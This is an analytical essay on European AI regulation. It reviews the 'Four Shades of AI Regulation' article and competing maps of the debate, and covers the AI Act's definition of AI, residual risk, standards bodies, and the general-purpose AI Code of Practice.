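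The Commission wanted to define AI with a broad list of techniques that it could update as they changed. Rights organisations also favoured a broad definition, since a refusal has the same effect whichever method produced it. Technology companies and banks objected that such a definition covered ordinary statistics. In December 2021 the European Central Bank suggested that credit scoring by logistic regression alone, under human supervision, should not count as high-risk if its impact was minor. A year later the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed statistical approaches from the definition to separate AI from simpler software. The European Parliament preferred wording close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the final text follows the OECD's revised definition of November 2023.

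The objection to the broad wording went beyond self-interest. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024) argues that recent regulatory proposals define AI so loosely that they would affect work in mathematics, statistics and engineering. But a narrow definition also has an odd result, because a bank that moves from logistic regression to a more complex model may take on all the high-risk duties, while a bank that keeps logistic regression may have none. That makes some sense if complex models are harder to check, but it doesn't help an applicant whom logistic regression treats unfairly.

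Data-protection law avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a definition of AI. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Both banks would have to take that ruling into account.

The Framework Convention defines an AI system in almost the same words as the AI Act, but the treaty requires states to provide remedies, while the Act requires companies to assess their products. This poses a problem for Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha's thesis, because lawmakers and diplomats converged on a definition and the disagreement about how to control AI continued.

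### Can a violation of rights be an acceptable risk?

Under the AI Act, a provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until it judges the remaining, or residual, risk acceptable. A post on Oxford Law Blogs calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". The idea is easy to defend for a lift, because no lift is perfectly safe and engineers can estimate how likely an accident is and what it would cost to make it less likely.

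This approach is harder to apply to discrimination. Suppose a credit model wrongly rejects 1% of 100,000 applicants because it uses their postcode as a proxy for ethnic origin. An engineer might call 1% a low residual risk, but a lawyer would see 1,000 people who may each have a claim. The bank could not answer any of those claims by showing that it treated the other 99,000 applicants fairly.

Rights law, like risk management, involves weighing interests against each other. European law lets states limit most rights if the limit has a legal basis and is proportionate to a legitimate aim, although a few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. The two approaches differ mostly in who does the weighing. When a court tests proportionality, whoever interferes with a right has to justify it, and the person affected can reply. In risk management, the provider decides in advance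 for everybody, in a file that applicants will probably never see. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental-rights protection and warn that the combination can fail.

Rights influence the Act before a provider starts its work. As Ho-Dac explains, a system should be in a higher risk class if it poses a more serious threat to a fundamental right, and the bans cover uses that lawmakers considered incompatible with those rights. The Framework Convention also has an article on risk management, under which measures depend on the severity and probability of harm. Risk assessment is therefore part of the rights arena, and critics have a better case against leaving it to the provider than against using it at all.

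Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, think the whole contrast is exaggerated. They reject the view that a commitment to rights drives European technology law, which they associate above all with the legal scholar Anu Bradford. They compare EU and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation, and conclude that the EU uses the language of rights as "rhetorical cover" for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They attribute these priorities to Europe's long history of holding separate states together. On this view, EU technology law was already about risk, so the AI Act did not abandon a rights-based tradition.

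This explains the design of the Act well, but it explains less well what happens once a right is in a legal text, whatever the lawmakers' motives. In the SCHUFA case, a person used data-protection law against a credit agency, and in the SyRI case, a court relied on the right to private life to rule against a government. People can still win cases with rights that lawmakers first included as cover, if they are able to invoke them in court.

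### What standards bodies decide

Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act does not tell them which measure of fairness to use. Researchers have shown that common measures conflict, so a standards committee that recommends one also favours one idea of equality over another. If the committee recommends none, each provider chooses. Either way, elected lawmakers do not decide. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would probably happen in standardisation.

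Defining "risk" also involves choosing whose interests count. ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and in practice these are usually the objectives of the organisation applying the standard. The AI Act addresses risks to other people. A bank could manage its own legal and financial risk very well under ISO 31000 and still harm applicants.

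Ho-Dac sets out the complaints that standards are private rules made without democratic debate and that the EU does not print their full text in its Official Journal, although they can have effects close to those of law. In March 2024, the Court of Justice partly addressed the lack of access when it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. It is still unclear who has a say in them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies.

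Ho-Dac nevertheless wants standards to include rights considerations. Many of the risks of high-risk AI are risks to rights, so a risk-management standard that left them out would fail to cover what the Act requires. Standards could also teach engineers what those rights involve. She does not think this would mean lawmakers had given up their role, because standards support the law, and the Commission and the courts can review them. She has some inside knowledge as a volunteer expert on the French standardisation commission for AI.

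Her argument is convincing for procedures. A committee can reasonably specify that a provider must consult affected people, check the results for each group and record why it chose a particular measure. A committee has much less authority to decide how large a difference between ethnic groups is acceptable.

The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by the end of April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the end of 2026, and released a first draft, on quality management, for public comment. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, largely because companies did not yet have standards to follow.

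The amendment that followed, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Duties for the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028. The standards are voluntary, so lawmakers could have let the duties apply without them. Until December 2027, a loan applicant who suspects a model treated them unfairly will have to rely mainly on data-protection and anti-discrimination law.

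## How well the four arenas divide the debate

Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha define the superintelligence arena by its topic, the certification arena by its members' profession, the rights arena by its members' shared attitude toward power, and the market arena by the European institutions that make it up. Because these criteria differ, one piece of work can belong to two arenas. For example, in 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Certification researchers routinely make such measurements, and rights campaigners have used this one to argue against police use of face recognition.

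A map of settings is likely to have some overlap, since the same researcher can present error rates at a conference and denounce a police force in a newspaper. But because of that overlap, nobody could use the map to work out how much of the debate belongs to each arena.

The thesis about definitions also fits some arenas better than others. It explains disputes over the wording of a statute much better than disputes about fairness or rights. In the market arena, the definition of AI determines whether a bank has any duties for its credit-scoring formula. In the certification arena, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about the meaning of fairness, although they agreed about what Compas was. The court that ruled against SyRI never had to decide whether SyRI was AI.

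The word "regulation" causes a similar problem. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws around the world, warns that using the term loosely can make people feel better protected than they are.

### Robots and algorithms in the press

Crépel and Cardon used a very different method and arrived at two camps. They collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms from 47 American and British news sources for the years 2015 to 2019. They labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and used them to train software to pick out the critical articles, which numbered 2,091, or about 7%. They then linked terms that occur in the same sentence and used an algorithm to sort the resulting network into 23 clusters.

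The largest cluster, with 22% of the critical articles, is about web algorithms such as Facebook's news feed. The next largest (18%) is about the future of AI, including predictions of human extinction, and lies at the opposite end of the network. Crépel and Cardon interpret the distance between them as a scale of autonomy, from software built into people's everyday surroundings to machines that act by themselves. They split the network in two along this scale, with 53% of the articles on the robot side and 47% on the algorithm side.

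The robot articles describe a danger to "humans" in general, decades or centuries away. The algorithm articles describe harm done that week or in recent months to particular people, such as children, Black patients or YouTube users. Crépel and Cardon call the robot side prophecy, because it leaves no room for a political settlement between people and machines, and the algorithm side critique, because it identifies companies to blame and agencies that could act. They add that critics of algorithms borrow from the prophecy when they describe software as a black box that even its designers cannot master. The superintelligence and rights arenas may therefore share some imagery.

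In Crépel and Cardon's count of newspaper articles, job automation accounts for 14% of the critical articles and killer robots for 11%, but neither topic has an obvious place in Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha's four arenas. The AI Act covers software used to hire or manage workers, but it does not address job losses, and it exempts purely military systems. A map based on newspapers, however, would include little about the people who develop fairness metrics or draft product standards, and Crépel and Cardon do not claim that their sample is representative.

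### Lawyers and manifestos

Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, a working paper from the European University Institute, sort the legal literature by how lawyers reason. One of their examples is a robot gardener that mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide. Their four models would lead lawyers to treat the case differently:

- Under the *black letter* model, they would ask who is liable under existing law.
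- Under the *emergent* model, they would ask whether robots raise problems that need a new branch of law.
- Under the *ethical* model, they would ask which moral principles the designers should have followed.
- Under the *risk regulation* model, they would try to make such accidents less likely before the robot goes on sale, or ban it.

Only the emergent model makes the answer depend mainly on what the technology is. Petit and De Cooman put the rights-based approach under black letter law, as one field of existing law. Their map shows that people in any of the four arenas could agree about the machine and the danger but still disagree about whether they need a new law. The map has no separate place for researchers who test machines.

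They also propose a fifth model, based on the scale of AI's effects on third parties. Courts would deal with isolated accidents like the cat's. Lawmakers would deal with effects on a large part of the population, after trying out different rules. Existential threats could justify regulating a technology before anyone has built it. Two legal scholars had therefore covered both superintelligence and garden robots in one scheme two years before "Four Shades of AI Regulation".

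In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) sort people into three groups by how they assess AI's risks, and compare one manifesto from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents those who fear extinction, and wants a global "off switch" for superintelligence. Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, represents critical scholars and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt their proposed remedy. This similarity is easy to miss when each group has its own arena. But three texts are a small sample for mapping the debate, and comparing manifestos is likely to miss people who sit on standards committees, since they seldom write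 them.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also summarise a 2023 study by Bakiner, who analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act. The study comes closer to testing the thesis about definitions. The respondents had competing ideas about the nature of AI, but they also disagreed about how far law can or should guide technology, which a shared definition would not have settled.

| Map | Material | Criterion of division | Groups |
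|---|---|---|---|
| Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha | Debates about AI regulation | The setting, with its actors, places and norms | Superintelligence, certification, rights, market |
| Crépel and Cardon | 2,091 critical press articles | How autonomous the machine is | Robots, algorithms |
| Petit and De Cooman | Legal scholarship and practice | How lawyers reason | Black letter, emergent, ethical, risk regulation |
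| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Three manifestos | How each group assesses risk | Existential-risk advocates, accelerationists, critical scholars |

### Accelerationists and rival states

The four-part map has no arena for Andreessen. Opponents of a law are part of the debate about it, although a map of ways to control AI can perhaps leave out people who do not want to control it. He would fit best in the superintelligence arena. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that he celebrates the self-improving machines that MIRI fears. He would be an awkward case for the thesis, because he and MIRI have much the same technology in mind but make opposite demands.

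Governments that treat AI as a source of national power are a larger omission from the four arenas. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a 2025 American executive order that presents AI as a strategic race, and a Chinese policy that makes it part of state-led industrial planning. Benyekhlef and Zhu (2024), in *La géopolitique de l'intelligence artificielle*, treat AI as a struggle between states for strategic advantage. Pajot (2024), writing for the French Institute of International Relations, lists the race for power, the fear of decline and the myth of the singularity as narratives that influence the development and regulation of AI.

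Only some of this came after May 2022. According to Cairn.info, an article in the same issue of *Réseaux* traces the rise and fall of Element AI, a Montreal company that the Canadian government celebrated before its sale to an American firm in 2020. The article describes "facilitative" regulation, in which the state supports an industry. This has little to do with keeping machines within accepted norms, so the market arena, which concerns safety control, does not cover it.

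The method could fairly easily include a fifth arena, in which AI is a strategic asset, the danger is that a rival gets ahead, and national governments exercise control through subsidies, export restrictions and military procurement.

### Loss of control enters European law

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models draw on at least three of the arenas. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems mainly by their intended use, which works badly for a model that can perform many tasks and that companies build into many products. Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for these models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", the risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate such risks, including loss of control over the model.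 Loss of control is the main worry of the superintelligence arena, and companies that want to sell these models in Europe now have a legal duty to address it.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers estimate this number, *C*, with a rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. On the same data, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption would not apply to it. It would apply to a model with 400 billion parameters, which would need 3.6 × 10^25. The threshold is only a proxy for capability,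 because a company may find a way to make the smaller model just as capable.

The Commission's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Fundamental rights have a weaker position, because they appear in a broader list that providers use to identify further risks, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) shows.

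A company that signs the safety chapter defines risk tiers and explains which risks it would accept. It runs lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and may give this estimate as a probability distribution. Companies now make these forecasts to comply with product law, although such forecasts were once a reason to call the superintelligence arena speculative.

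Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the statement on superintelligence, chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter. He and the other chairs published a statement with it, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to consider capabilities as well as computing power. This conflict does center on a definition, but the dispute is over which models count as the most advanced rather than what AI is.

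People in the superintelligence arena ask how to keep control of a machine that could outwit its makers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also covers this risk, but its overarching objective is to improve the functioning of the internal market, and providers have to keep the risk "acceptable" by criteria they propose themselves. If the map means that each arena keeps its own danger, controllers and instruments, the Code is a counterexample. The map is still useful for following an idea from one arena to another and seeing what changed on the way.

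The tests have also changed. Certification research supplied the idea of proving a property by measurement, but signatories of the Code acknowledge that the best methods for ensuring safety are still evolving. Their evaluations are closer to research than to certification. The map does not explain why lawmakers began to address loss of control over AI when they did. The release of ChatGPT seems a more likely reason than any change in the definition of AI.

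### The label, the mapmakers and the role of interests

The label "transhumanist speculations" makes the members of one arena sound like believers in transhumanism. This is a real fault, because a map of a controversy should describe each side in terms that side could accept. French sociologists associated AI futurism with transhumanism loosely at the time. Crépel and Cardon connect a generation of AI futurists with the rise of transhumanism, and their examples include Noel Sharkey and Toby Walsh, two researchers who have campaigned against autonomous weapons. The label does fit the arena's origins, and changing it would not affect the rest of the map. But it fits less well now. Bareis and colleagues note that fears once confined to science fiction now shape debates in politics and among NGOs.

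The two arenas that Smuha and Meneceur knew firsthand are both largely European, and the map leaves out Washington and Beijing. This is probably not a coincidence. But people who have worked inside an institution can describe how it operates better than most outsiders can, and those who drew the other maps have positions too. Petit and De Cooman use their map to introduce their own model of regulation, and Oldenburg and Papyshev end with a case for "pragmatic" governance.

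The objection that interests explain more than definitions is harder to answer. De Cooman (2024), in *La construction du Règlement UE sur l'intelligence artificielle*, calls the AI Act the product of negotiations and power relations, and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), in *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, links the shape of international rules to divergent interests. Petit and De Cooman give an example in which definitions play almost no part. As cars become more autonomous, there is less reason to make drivers buy insurance. If drivers no longer had to buy it, insurers would have to negotiate with a few carmakers instead of millions of drivers, who have much less bargaining power. Insurers therefore have a motive to lobby for compulsory driver insurance, however they define a self-driving car.

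An interest often needs a definition before it can have any legal effect. A bank that wants to avoid the high-risk duties has to argue that its formula is not AI, and an AI company may have to argue about a threshold. Interests and convictions can also be hard to tell apart. According to the European Commission, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code, whereas Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Musk is the dominant personality on the robot side of Crépel and Cardon's press map and has warned about superintelligence for years. xAI's choice may reflect that concern, a wish to avoid the chapters on copyright and transparency, or both.

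### Reception

"Four Shades of AI Regulation" seems to have had little influence on later scholarship. Crépel and Cardon, writing in the same journal issue, cite it in a sentence about public and private initiatives on AI ethics but do not use its arenas. Web searches found no study that applies the four arenas and no published criticism of them, although a citation index might list some. The article may have had fewer readers because it is in French and describes a draft law that later changed a great deal.

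Other French researchers have since divided up the same debate. *Les quatre éthiques de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) distinguishes four kinds of discourse on AI ethics, including computer ethics and algorithmic ethics. *Réseaux* has published Beaudouin and Maxwell's work on Compas and a 2023 article, listed by Cairn.info, that follows AI ethics through the media, scientific and political arenas as it became a public problem. The article's use of arenas is weak evidence that "Four Shades of AI Regulation" influenced it, because sociologists were using the notion long before 2022.
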